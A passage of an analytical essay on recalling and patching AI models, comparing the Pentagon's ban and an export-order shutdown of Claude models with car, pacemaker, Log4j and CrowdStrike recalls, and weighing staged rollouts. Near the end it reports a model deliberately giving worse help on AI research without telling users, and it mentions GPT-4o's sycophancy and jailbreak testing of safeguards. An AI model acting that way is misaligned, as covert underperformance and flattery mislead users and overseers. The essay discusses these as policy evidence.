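| Fallback | No other company's model on classified networks at first | Opus 4.8, other Claude models and rivals' models |
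| Who controlled the servers | Palantir and Amazon hosted Claude for the military | Anthropic and its cloud partners |
| Who had to act | Each military unit and contractor | Mainly Anthropic |
| Time until use ended | About seven months, by the official account | Less than seven hours |
| Afterwards | An appeals court upheld the ban in September | Fable returned, with a patch, after 19 days |

Anthropic offered Fable to the general public at once, while Claude entered the Pentagon through one approved network and contract at a time. Fable spread faster but was far easier to remove. This fits the evidence on business customers and on GPT-4o, where dependence seemed to come from the time people had spent building on a model or growing used to it. Fable was more like Tay and Galactica, which their makers pulled within days, than a model in service for a year.

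But we can't isolate the effect of time in use from these two cases. The Pentagon had used Claude for longer, had built more on it, had no approved substitute and had to remove it system by system. Any one of these differences might explain most of the gap. If OpenAI's models had already been running on classified networks in February, the phase-out might have taken weeks despite everything staff had built. A good test would be to withdraw the same model from similar customers after one month and after 12, all with the same fallback.

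The developer didn't choose either withdrawal, so the two cases offer little evidence on whether wide adoption makes developers reluctant to act. The closest evidence is Anthropic's reported refusal to patch or withdraw Fable. The company's stated reason was that the flaw was minor, and it mentioned its hundreds of millions of users only as a supporting point, so it might have refused even with a thousand users.

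The cases offer more evidence about governments. The Pentagon, which would bear the disruption itself, gave its own staff and contractors six months and then extended the deadline. The Commerce Department, which issued the export order, gave Anthropic's customers no notice. This contrast doesn't prove that the government cared less about other people's disruption, because the two departments had different concerns and an attacker could have used a flaw in Fable immediately. But it is what one would expect if the pace of a withdrawal depends on who bears the disruption.

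### Relying on one supplier

Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", even apart from its dispute with Anthropic. If another company's model had become better than Claude, he said, soldiers would have been left with the worse one. This reliance also made Claude harder to withdraw.

Signing a contract with a second supplier doesn't solve this immediately. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic, yet the department was still testing replacements more than three months later. ChatGPT and Grok did not join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A fallback becomes useful once it has passed the security checks and staff have tried it on their own work. An organisation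 has to pay for these checks and trials in advance, even though it may never need the model.

The right fallback also depends on what might be withdrawn. Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for Fable because the order named only two models. It would have been useless to a Pentagon contractor because the Pentagon's ban covered everything Anthropic made. A second American supplier would have solved the contractor's problem but might not protect a European hospital from a broader export order. For this reason, the French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau urged Europeans after the June shutdown to back companies such as Mistral AI in Paris.

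A fallback model can also have the same fault as the model it replaces. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could both do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do. If so, customers who switched were using models with much the same ability as the one that had prompted the order, and the shutdown removed little danger. If the government had applied the same standard to every model, those customers might have had nothing to switch to.

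Customers that depend on a model can also come to oppose the developer's ability to correct it. In upholding the Pentagon's ban, the appeals court cited Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. For an army that relies on a model, a supplier who can restrict it or turn it off is a risk. British hospitals and French companies could draw the same conclusion from what happened in June. Some may respond by moving to open-weight models, whose faulty versions could not be recalled.

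## What recalls of cars, devices and software show

For decades, makers of cars, medical devices and software have corrected products already in use, and some must count how many they reach. Their records allow a broader test of premise 3 than two withdrawals of Claude do. The most useful measure is the share of affected units corrected within a given time.

A car recall usually means a free repair and the owner keeps the car, so it is closer to patching an AI model than to recalling one.

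### How many recalled cars get repaired

In the United States, a car maker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), write to owners within 60 days and offer a free remedy. It then reports the number of repaired cars every quarter for two years and annually for three more. The agency calculates the completion rate by dividing the number of repaired cars by the number in the recall, excluding scrapped, exported or stolen cars.

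NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022. By the fifth quarterly report, the major makers had repaired 61% of the cars, with rates ranging from 52% for recalls begun in 2015 to 69% for those begun in 2022. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a slightly higher average of 65.8% for 2012 to 2022. About a third of cars with a known safety defect therefore still have it more than a year after a free repair becomes available.

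The agency tested 13 possible predictors of the completion rate. The three best were the age of the oldest car in the recall, the manufacturer, and how long owners had to wait for a remedy. The number of cars in the recall was also tested but was not among the best three, which counts against the idea that a product becomes harder to correct, unit for unit, simply because more people own it. The evidence is modest, though, because predictions based on the best three were within ten percentage points of the true rate for only 61% of recalls.

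Older cars are less likely to be repaired in a recall, mainly because makers lose touch with their owners. Roughly 84% to 87% of recalled cars up to three years old are repaired. Their owners still visit the maker's dealers for servicing and warranty work, so the dealers have their contact details. Older cars pass to new owners who use independent garages. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired cars change owner or address each year. At that rate, a list of addresses would be right for only about a third of the cars after three years. One maker's representatives went door to door and found that nearly half of the registration records were wrong.

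However, the agency's completion rates don't fall steadily with age. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, the rate was 84% when the oldest car was up to three years old, 34% when it was four to nine, and 63% when it was ten or more. One likely reason is that makers don't report repairs by model year, so a recall of mostly new cars counts as old if it includes a few old ones. A few very large recalls can also dominate a group's average. The figures are good evidence that recalls of new cars have the highest completion rates, but not of how quickly the rate falls after that.

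When remedies are delayed, a smaller share of the recalled cars also tends to get repaired. Makers repair about 80% of the cars when they have a remedy ready within 60 days of reporting the defect, but about 50% when owners have to wait a year. Owners who hear of a danger and then learn that no part is available may lose interest, although the agency can't separate this effect from other causes.

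A defect that takes years to find is harder to correct because by then the maker has sold more cars and lost track of more of their owners. NHTSA says earlier detection has led to smaller recalls with completion rates of at least 80%.

### Takata's air bags

The largest car recall in US history involves air bags made by Takata, a supplier to 19 car makers. The chemical that inflates them breaks down over years of heat and humidity, and a degraded inflator can explode and throw metal at the people in the car. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* counts 28 deaths and at least 400 reported injuries in the United States, and more than 67 million recalled air bags.

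Progress was slow at first, according to figures in Insurance Journal (2017), the Las Vegas Review-Journal and Axios (2020).

| Date | Air bags recalled so far | Not yet replaced | Share not yet replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 43 million | 25 million | 58% |
| End of 2018 | 50 million | 16.7 million | 33% |
| January 2020 | 56 million | 15.9 million | 28% |

Carmakers made 7.5 million repairs in 2019, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020), but the number outstanding barely fell because the regulator kept adding groups of cars to the recall. Carmakers were still recalling more cars in November 2026, when Honda and Toyota added 1.12 million US vehicles, Potter reported in *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*.

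Twelve years after the recall began, more than 4.8 million vehicles still have the old inflators, according to a CARFAX count reported by Dealership Guy, a news site for car dealers. CARFAX, a vehicle-history company, had counted six million two years earlier. It also says that owners scrap 4.5% of vehicles each year. At that rate, scrapping would account for more than 500,000 of the 1.2 million drop, or nearly half. Owners probably scrap cars this old faster than average, so repairs may explain even less of the drop.

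Scale made the Takata recall harder because so many carmakers needed replacement inflators at once that there weren't enough, and the regulator had to decide which cars got them first. Mercedes-Benz repaired 70% of cars in its other recalls but only 12% in its Takata recalls, though many of the Takata cars were also old. Developers can copy a software patch at almost no cost, so they don't face this kind of shortage. The closest equivalent for AI is a shortage of computing capacity to run a replacement model.

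Makers can reach many of the remaining owners if they try hard enough. Letters often failed because owners didn't understand them. Some who had received several notices thought the air bag might simply fail to inflate. Inconvenience also kept owners away, and 40% of owners in a 2018 survey gave it as their main reason for not getting a repair. Makers then sent mechanics to people's homes, offered free towing and loan cars, and got state motor-vehicle departments to write to owners. NHTSA reports that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a do-not-drive warning rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018.

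Australia went further and refused to register unrepaired cars. Carmakers there completed 99.9% of the recall. On 1 December 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a fund that compensates Takata's victims, asked every US state to adopt a similar rule, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*. The regulator has warned that tying registration to repairs would hurt poorer households most, because they own more of the old cars and may have no other way to travel.

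### Tesla's remote recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States since 2012. Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises, lacked adequate safeguards against misuse by drivers. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role.

Tesla sent the remedy over the internet, so owners did not have to visit a workshop. The next table compares this recall with four smaller Tesla recalls. Its sources, all from NHTSA, are *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) for Autopilot, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V679* (2025) for the brake-fluid warning, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V235* (2025) for the suspension, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026) for the air bag and *Recall Annual Report 23V385* (2026) for the steering wheel.

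| Fault | How Tesla fixed it | Cars | Share fixed after eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | Remote update | 2,031,220 | 98.8% |
| Missing low-brake-fluid warning | Remote update | 54,676 | 99.1% |
| Suspension part could separate | Workshop | 422 | 69% |
| Wrong driver's air bag | Workshop | 194 | 76% |
| Steering wheel could come off | Workshop | 137 | 77% |

Tesla had updated 90% of the Autopilot cars by the first quarterly report and 98.4% by the fifth, compared with the 61% average for major makers. The two recalls with the most cars were also the most complete. The workshop recalls are so small that a few owners can change the completion rates a lot, and Tesla fixed the last of the 137 steering wheels within another year. Even so, how the fix was delivered clearly mattered much more than how many cars needed it.

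Reaching a car is not the same as making it safe. In April 2024, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the Autopilot remedy worked, described in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, gives the reasons:

- Twenty cars had crashed after receiving the update, in the same three types of crash that the original investigation had identified.
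- The agency's test drivers covered the camera that watches the driver, and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.
- One part of the remedy, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on that was meant to reduce confusion, was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could turn it on or off, even while driving.
- Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of another part, which monitors drivers more closely just after they engage Autopilot.

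The 20 crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, because crashes may still have become rarer per mile driven with Autopilot. To check this, the agency asked Tesla how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. The camera test is more direct evidence of a weak remedy, though it covers only one condition. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

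Other remote fixes have satisfied the regulator. In June 2026, it closed an investigation into power-steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas after the company sent out new software, Quartz (2026) reported. It also ended an inquiry into a remote-control driving feature after Tesla released several updates to help the car detect obstacles and blocked cameras. The incidents had been infrequent and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The Autopilot fault may be harder to fix because it depends on how drivers behave as well as what the car does.

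A completion rate can therefore be misleading on its own. If a remote update reached 98% of cars but prevented only 30% of the relevant crashes in those cars, it would prevent about 29% of all such crashes. A workshop repair that reached 61% of cars and always worked would prevent 61%.

### Pacemakers and the duty to keep track

In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an update to the built-in software of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers. Someone nearby with the right equipment could have used a flaw in the old software to drain the battery or change the patient's heart rhythm. The FDA classified the update as a recall, although patients kept their pacemakers.

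Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Earlier updates suggested that about 0.003% of pacemakers would stop working altogether, or about 14 if all 465,000 patients had the update. The FDA knew of no patient whom an attacker had harmed, so it advised patients to discuss the update with their doctor at their next regular visit. The patch could be worse than the fault for a few people, so updating every pacemaker was not obviously the right goal.

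US rules let the FDA order the makers of certain high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, to track each one to the patient who has it, so they don't have to search for owners as car makers do. If the FDA asks, the maker has ten working days to supply the patient's name and address. Patients can refuse to share their details with the maker, so the records can have gaps. Even when the maker knows whom to contact, each patient still has to decide whether to come in.

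### Log4j, a fault inside other software

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021, its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a flaw that became known as Log4Shell. An attacker could type a specially written line into a login form or chat box. If the program recorded that line, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

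Many companies didn't know they had Log4j. A payroll program might use a reporting tool, which uses a search library, which uses Log4j. The payroll company can't always fix the flaw itself, and may have to wait for the makers of the search library and the reporting tool to update their products. Google's researchers found that the flaw affected more than 17,000 packages in the main public collection of Java software, about 4% of the total. Most of those packages did not use Log4j directly.

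Apache published a fix almost immediately, but it was incomplete. Apache released three more versions before the end of the month to deal with related flaws, so people who had updated promptly had to update again.

No register of Log4j users exists, so nobody can calculate a completion rate like the one for cars, but two security companies have measured parts of the problem. In late 2023, Veracode scanned about 38,000 applications and found that 2.8% still had a version with the Log4Shell flaw. Another 32% used a much older line of Log4j that Apache had stopped supporting in 2015. Sonatype, which runs the main public collection of Java libraries, found that about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025, or roughly 40 million, were of vulnerable versions.

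These figures measure different things. Veracode's customers pay to have their software checked, so they probably fix more flaws than most companies do. Sonatype's figure includes automated systems that download the same file repeatedly, and it doesn't show how many of those copies are exposed to attackers. But four years after the fix, people were still downloading new copies of the faulty version when a safe one was free from the same place. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain for "perhaps a decade or longer".

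### CrowdStrike's faulty update

A remote update system can deliver a bad patch as fast as a good one. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on companies' computers and receives frequent updates describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates made Windows machines crash, then crash again each time they restarted. The update required 21 pieces of information but the software supplied only 20, and when the software looked for the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checks had let the update through.

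CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks depended on some of them.

Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. A computer that crashed on starting often couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to restart many machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

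CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Its frequent threat updates bypassed those controls because customers needed the updates quickly. After the failure, the company began sending threat updates to a small test group first and then to larger groups, watching for problems at each step. It also gave customers more control over when they receive these updates and added further checks to the software.

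### How AI models compare

A hosted model behind an alias is most like a Tesla that receives remote updates, because the developer can reach almost everyone quickly, however many users there are. In some ways the developer is better placed than Tesla, which has to wait for each car to connect and install the new software. The developer can also stop the model altogether, whereas a Tesla with the old software still drives.

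Checking whether a remedy works is just as difficult for AI. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't cover techniques nobody had reported yet. If a fault lies in how people come to rely on a chatbot, the developer may need months of data to learn whether a patch helped, even if every user received it on the first day.

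Customers whose software uses a fixed snapshot of a model are more like the owners of ordinary cars, because they have to act to get the correction. The developer has an account for each of them, much as a pacemaker's maker has a patient's address, but it may not know about the products those customers have built for others. Some new cars show a recall notice on the dashboard screen when the driver starts the car. The notice typically comes back every seven days if nobody dismisses it, and the cycle starts again if the car is still unrepaired after 90 days. Kim's proposal to put retirement warnings in the API's responses works the same way, since both reach whoever is using the product now, even if the maker's contact records are out of date.

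The CrowdStrike failure resembles a bad update to an alias in how quickly it spread. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o also reached ChatGPT's users in about a day. But a hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so a bad update normally leaves customers' machines able to receive the next one, and the developer can restore the old version for everyone. The comparison is closer for an AI agent with permission to change files or settings on a customer's computer, since restoring the old model would not undo any changes the agent had made.

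People copy open-weight models into other products, as they do with Log4j, often through several intermediaries, and nobody has a complete list of where the copies are. Models are harder to correct than Log4j for two reasons. First, a corrected model may answer differently across every task, while moving to a safe version of Log4j usually leaves the rest of the program working as before. Second, someone who has downloaded a model for its dangerous abilities has a reason not to correct it, whereas a company with a vulnerable copy of Log4j has a reason to fix it because the company is the likely victim.

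The Takata airbag recall suggests what might happen if a model as widely shared as Alibaba's Qwen were faulty. But each of the 19 car makers involved had at least some record of its buyers, which an open-weight developer often lacks.

In most of these cases, the share of units that makers corrected had less to do with how many were in use than with how the correction reached them and how much time had passed. A high share can still leave many units uncorrected. After two years of updates, Tesla had not reached 1.2% of the Autopilot cars, or almost 24,000 cars.

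### The European Commission's power to order a recall

Governments can sometimes force makers to correct their products. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The article calls this a request, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

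The Commission has milder options. It can demand documents and test the model. If the tests raise serious concern about a Europe-wide risk, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk while the model stays in service. It can also open talks before making any such request and, if the provider offers suitable commitments, make them binding and close the matter. This procedure suits a disputed fault better than the export-control order that shut off Fable 5 within hours, but it could be slow in an emergency.

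An order could work quickly on a hosted model, because the provider could refuse requests from inside the EU. OpenAI did this in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after the country's data-protection authority objected to ChatGPT. Companies can estimate a user's location much more easily than check their nationality, so a European order might not force a worldwide shutdown the way the American one did. Some Europeans would get around the block by disguising their location, and people elsewhere would still use the faulty model.

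Adoption could make the Commission hesitate too, because European hospitals and businesses would lose the service and complain to their governments. The Commission would find it harder to act against a model that much of Europe used at work than against one that had just launched, even though its legal power is the same in both cases.

An order would achieve much less for a model that people have already downloaded. The provider could remove the official download page, stop offering the model through its own service and warn the users it knows about, but it couldn't retrieve the copies. Article 93 doesn't explain what recalling a model would involve. The Act's definition of a recall concerns AI systems and requires only that a measure aim to end their use. A provider that asked everyone to delete the model might therefore argue that it had complied, even if few people did so.

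National authorities could act against some of the remaining copies. The Act lets them order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, which could include a product built on the faulty model. They would have to find and deal with these products one at a time, and they would miss people running the model privately. Australia could get nearly every Takata air bag replaced because drivers needed the state's permission to use their cars, but people can run a downloaded model on a laptop without permission.

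## Staged rollout and other ways to keep correction possible

A recall is easiest while few people have the product. This is the main reason to release an AI model in stages, starting with small groups, so that people can find faults before everyone is using it. Staging slows adoption, and premise 5 is that the benefits of slower adoption outweigh its drawbacks.

### The four parts of a staged rollout

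To stage a rollout properly, a developer has to settle four things before it starts:

1. who is in each group
2. what it will measure while each group uses the model
3. what result permits the move to the next group
4. what result triggers a return to a smaller group or an earlier model

A slow launch means fewer people meet a fault in the first weeks, but it is only a delay unless the developer checks for faults and must base its next step on what it finds. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses a looser definition of staged release, which covers any gradual release "over a predetermined amount of time", so a fixed timetable would qualify even if nobody checked anything.

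Medical trials have all four parts. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused COVID-19 trials when a participant fell ill, whether or not the treatment was to blame. The companies had agreed beforehand that an illness was a reason to pause and investigate. An independent board investigates such a case and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. This was cumbersome for AstraZeneca, which needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

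O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar trigger for AI. If there is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer would keep the model running for a list of safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it has a fix.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eight set conditions for halting a planned deployment. For instance, OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to deploy a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Conditions like these determine whether a launch goes ahead, but a company can still release a model that meets them to all its users at once.

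Companies also stage launches for reasons unrelated to faults. Anthropic said it was rolling out Claude Fable 5 "in stages". At launch, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then remove it, then restore it when there was enough computing capacity.

### GPT-2's nine-month release

The best-documented early example of staged rollout is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse, so it published the weights of a small version and withheld the larger ones. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted its "staged release" policy only in May, after the first version was out.

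The four versions of GPT-2 had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI published the last nine months after the first. Each stage released a larger model to the whole public. OpenAI also gave four research partners access to the larger versions, including the largest before its release. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, and the universities of Oregon and Texas studied its biases and ways of detecting its output. OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse.

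The findings were mixed. People rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest model. But Middlebury had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, although the company had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

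That may have been the right decision. However, OpenAI had said in August only that malicious use or a partner's findings "could change" its plan, without specifying which findings would, so nobody can tell whether any result would have stopped the release. The fourth part was impossible from the start, because OpenAI could decline to publish the next size but could not take back weights that people had downloaded.

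The company's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges several difficulties. The researchers found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication and saw an urgent need for a principled way to do it. Each partnership took long negotiations, so they suggested vetting partners once and then giving them access to several models. Every extra partner also made a leak more likely. The researchers monitored public forums and found little sign of planned misuse, but they warned that this monitoring could miss skilled criminals and governments.

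Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI was unsure how soon other laboratories would publish a similar model. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by the time it published the largest version, others had released bigger models. OpenAI completed the staged release mainly to give other developers an example of the whole process.

### Limited releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google and JPMorganChase among the launch partners.

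Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. That count measures how useful the model was to defenders, and the update has little about faults in the model itself. It also makes general release conditional on "far stronger safeguards" against misuse. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations and wrote that it had "yet to develop" such safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and called the safeguards robust enough.

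The work was presumably almost finished on 2 June, but the public could not tell how close Anthropic was, because "far stronger" is not a standard that outsiders can check. At launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. If Anthropic had published a threshold beforehand, readers could have seen whether that progress was a reason to wait.

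The two months with trusted partners could reveal little about these safeguards, which Anthropic was still developing. Yet the weakness that led to Fable's shutdown was in the safeguards. Anthropic had widened access to the underlying ability in stages, but it moved the new safeguards from selected testers to the general public in one step.

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the request of the White House's cyber and science offices, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, about 20 companies got access with the government's approval, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department had cleared a wide release by 8 July, according to Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026).

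OpenAI described the preview as a period of further testing and expected general release in "the coming weeks". The description included this timeframe but no test result required for release. A government clearance shows that somebody was satisfied, but outsiders need to know the criteria to judge the decision.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 (2026) | GPT-5.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
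| Who was in each group | The public for each size; four research partners for the larger versions | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more, then the public | About 20 companies, then the public |
| What the developer measured | Credibility, extremist use, bias, detectability, talk of misuse | Flaws found in software; resistance to jailbreaks | Further testing, described only in general terms |
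| What permitted the next step | OpenAI's judgement of the findings | Safeguards that Anthropic judged strong enough | Clearance by the Commerce Department |
| What would trigger a return | Nothing could | None announced | None mentioned in OpenAI's description of the preview |

All three developers' accounts are clearest on the first part and weakest on the fourth. The companies may still have had internal rules. OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes stop a model before launch. But a company can easily reinterpret a trigger that only it knows once the model is earning money.

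### What staging saves and what it costs

The most familiar objection to small trials is that they miss rare faults, as the rule of three implies. A staged rollout partly answers this, because its later groups are large. Suppose that 100 million people want a new model and would each have five conversations a day. The developer releases it to 10,000 people, then 100,000, then a million, then ten million, waiting a week at each stage before releasing it to everyone. The developer recognises a fault after about 30 occurrences, needs three days to correct it, and doesn't move to a larger group until the fault is corrected.

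| | Fault in one conversation in 100,000 | Fault in one conversation in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences if everyone gets the model at once | About 15,000 | 180 |
| Occurrences in the staged rollout | 45 | 45 |
| Group in which the developer recognises the fault | Second | Fourth |
| Days of use given up per occurrence avoided | 190,000 | 21 million |

The last row lets us test premise 5. Most people wait about four weeks, so together they lose more than 2.8 billion days of using the new model. Suppose its improvement over the old model, which they can still use, is worth ten cents a day to each person. Staging then pays for itself if each occurrence of the more common fault does at least $19,000 of damage, or $2.1 million for the rarer one. If only one release in ten contains such a fault, the damage has to be ten times as large. A fault that sometimes helps someone attack a hospital's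 computers could do that much damage, but a fondness for goblins could not.

If each stage lasts a day instead of a week, the staged rollout still avoids 99% of the occurrences of the more common fault, and the damage needed to justify it falls to about $4,300 per occurrence. But stages this short don't help with the rarer fault, because everyone has the model by the time the developer recognises it. CrowdStrike, which began staging its threat updates after the crash of July 2024, faces the same trade-off between speed and the chance of catching a problem.

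Being able to restore the old model matters even more. If the developer can do this for everyone the moment it recognises the fault, releasing to everyone at once also causes only about 30 occurrences. In practice, someone has to read the reports first, and a day spent doing so would add 5,000 occurrences of the more common fault. Even so, the example supports the conclusion that a slow release is most useful when the old model is difficult to restore. The economic models lead to the same conclusion through different reasoning.

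### Choosing the testers

Trusted partners use models differently from typical users. Testing by Apple's security engineers, for example, will not reveal what a lonely teenager does with a chatbot. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, recommends letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access, so that the testers cover a wider range of uses.

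The developer of a popular app can also pick its first group of users at random, which makes the group representative. This doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing, as when OpenAI tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update on ordinary users and the trial failed because it measured whether they liked the answers. Random users are also unsuitable for testing resistance to deliberate misuse, since few of them will try to break the safeguards. A rollout therefore needs different testers for different faults, and probably a separate condition for each.

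Testers may also hesitate to criticise a developer that can cut off their access. The 2021 survey suggests that a neutral "staged release board" would reduce this fear. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners offered some protection. Partners had to submit each paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could withhold permission to publish only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety ground.

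In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Toh and Jain go further and propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the rules for who may use models of different abilities. Outside control would make the conditions harder for a company to weaken. But the regulator would need enough staff to keep up with several major releases a month, or its backlog would delay them.

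### Harms that outlast the trial

Some harms take longer to appear than any company is likely to wait before a full release. Solaiman writes that serious research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. GPT-5.6's preview lasted about 12 days, and Mythos-class models reached the public after about two months, so neither trial could have shown how a year of daily use affects people.

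A much longer trial gives its members time to become dependent on the model. The Pentagon brought Claude into its classified networks slowly, and still needed about seven months to remove it. Staging limits how many people depend on a faulty model, but the first group can still come to depend on it heavily. A developer could reduce that dependence by telling early users that their access may end and asking them not to build anything important on the model yet. However, the trial would reveal less if nobody used the model for important work.

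A developer could instead release the model widely but keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for a year. If 1% of 100 million users stayed on the old version, the developer could compare a million people with everyone else. This wouldn't protect the other 99 million from a harm that develops slowly, but it would help the developer detect one, which is otherwise difficult when nearly everybody has switched. The people left behind would go without the new model and may object or go to a competitor, and the developer would have to keep the old version running.

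### Who has to wait

During a staged rollout, people outside the first group go without the model's benefits. OpenAI raised this objection while complying with the government's request, writing that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, developers and cyber defenders who need them, and it didn't want the arrangement to become the long-term default. After June's expansion, about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind.

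Early access also gives the insiders an advantage over everyone else. Several of Project Glasswing's launch partners are among the world's largest technology companies, and a smaller software maker that competes with them had to wait. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues warned in 2019 that sharing models privately could create conflicts of interest in commercial settings. Random selection would avoid this favouritism, but Anthropic could hardly have given a powerful hacking tool to 50 random organisations.

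In this case, though, the delay was also meant to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Judging by Anthropic's own numbers, defenders could probably use only part of that time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75. Fable 5 came out 18 days after that date. A typical serious flaw took two weeks to fix, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The unfinished repairs made Fable 5's safeguards more important, because attackers couldn't easily use the model for hacking if those safeguards held.

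Developers also learn from wide release. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the Fable launch, describes how the model deliberately gave worse help with some AI research without telling the user. After a furious reaction, Anthropic quickly changed the rule so that Fable tells users when it refuses such a request or hands it to a weaker model. But a few hundred AI researchers would probably have made the same complaint in a trial, so this is better evidence for outside testing than for releasing to everyone.

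Gans's theory favours fast adoption when people can learn only by using AI, but he recommends "more small-scale experiments" in place of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. He favours this caution because he considers unintended consequences hard to reverse. How small the experiments should be depends on what they can detect. In his two-period example, where the chance of finding a harm equals the share of people using AI, the best first group was 59% of users. A trial with 1% of users would be worth about twice as much as that first stage if it had a 90% chance of revealing the harm, and it would still be the better choice with a 40% chance.

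### Rivals who do not wait

A developer that stages a release may lose customers to one that doesn't. The effect of staging on safety depends on the kind of fault. If the danger is an ability, such as hacking, staging delays it only until somebody else releases a model with the same ability. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have such a model within six to 12 months, and that they could release it without safeguards. With GPT-2, somebody else released a comparable model before the last stage of the rollout.

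Staging an update can still protect users from faults in a particular product. GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, didn't depend on what rivals released, so OpenAI could have protected its users by staging the update. Competition makes this caution more expensive, but many updates go to people who already use the product, so a delay of a few days probably loses few of them.

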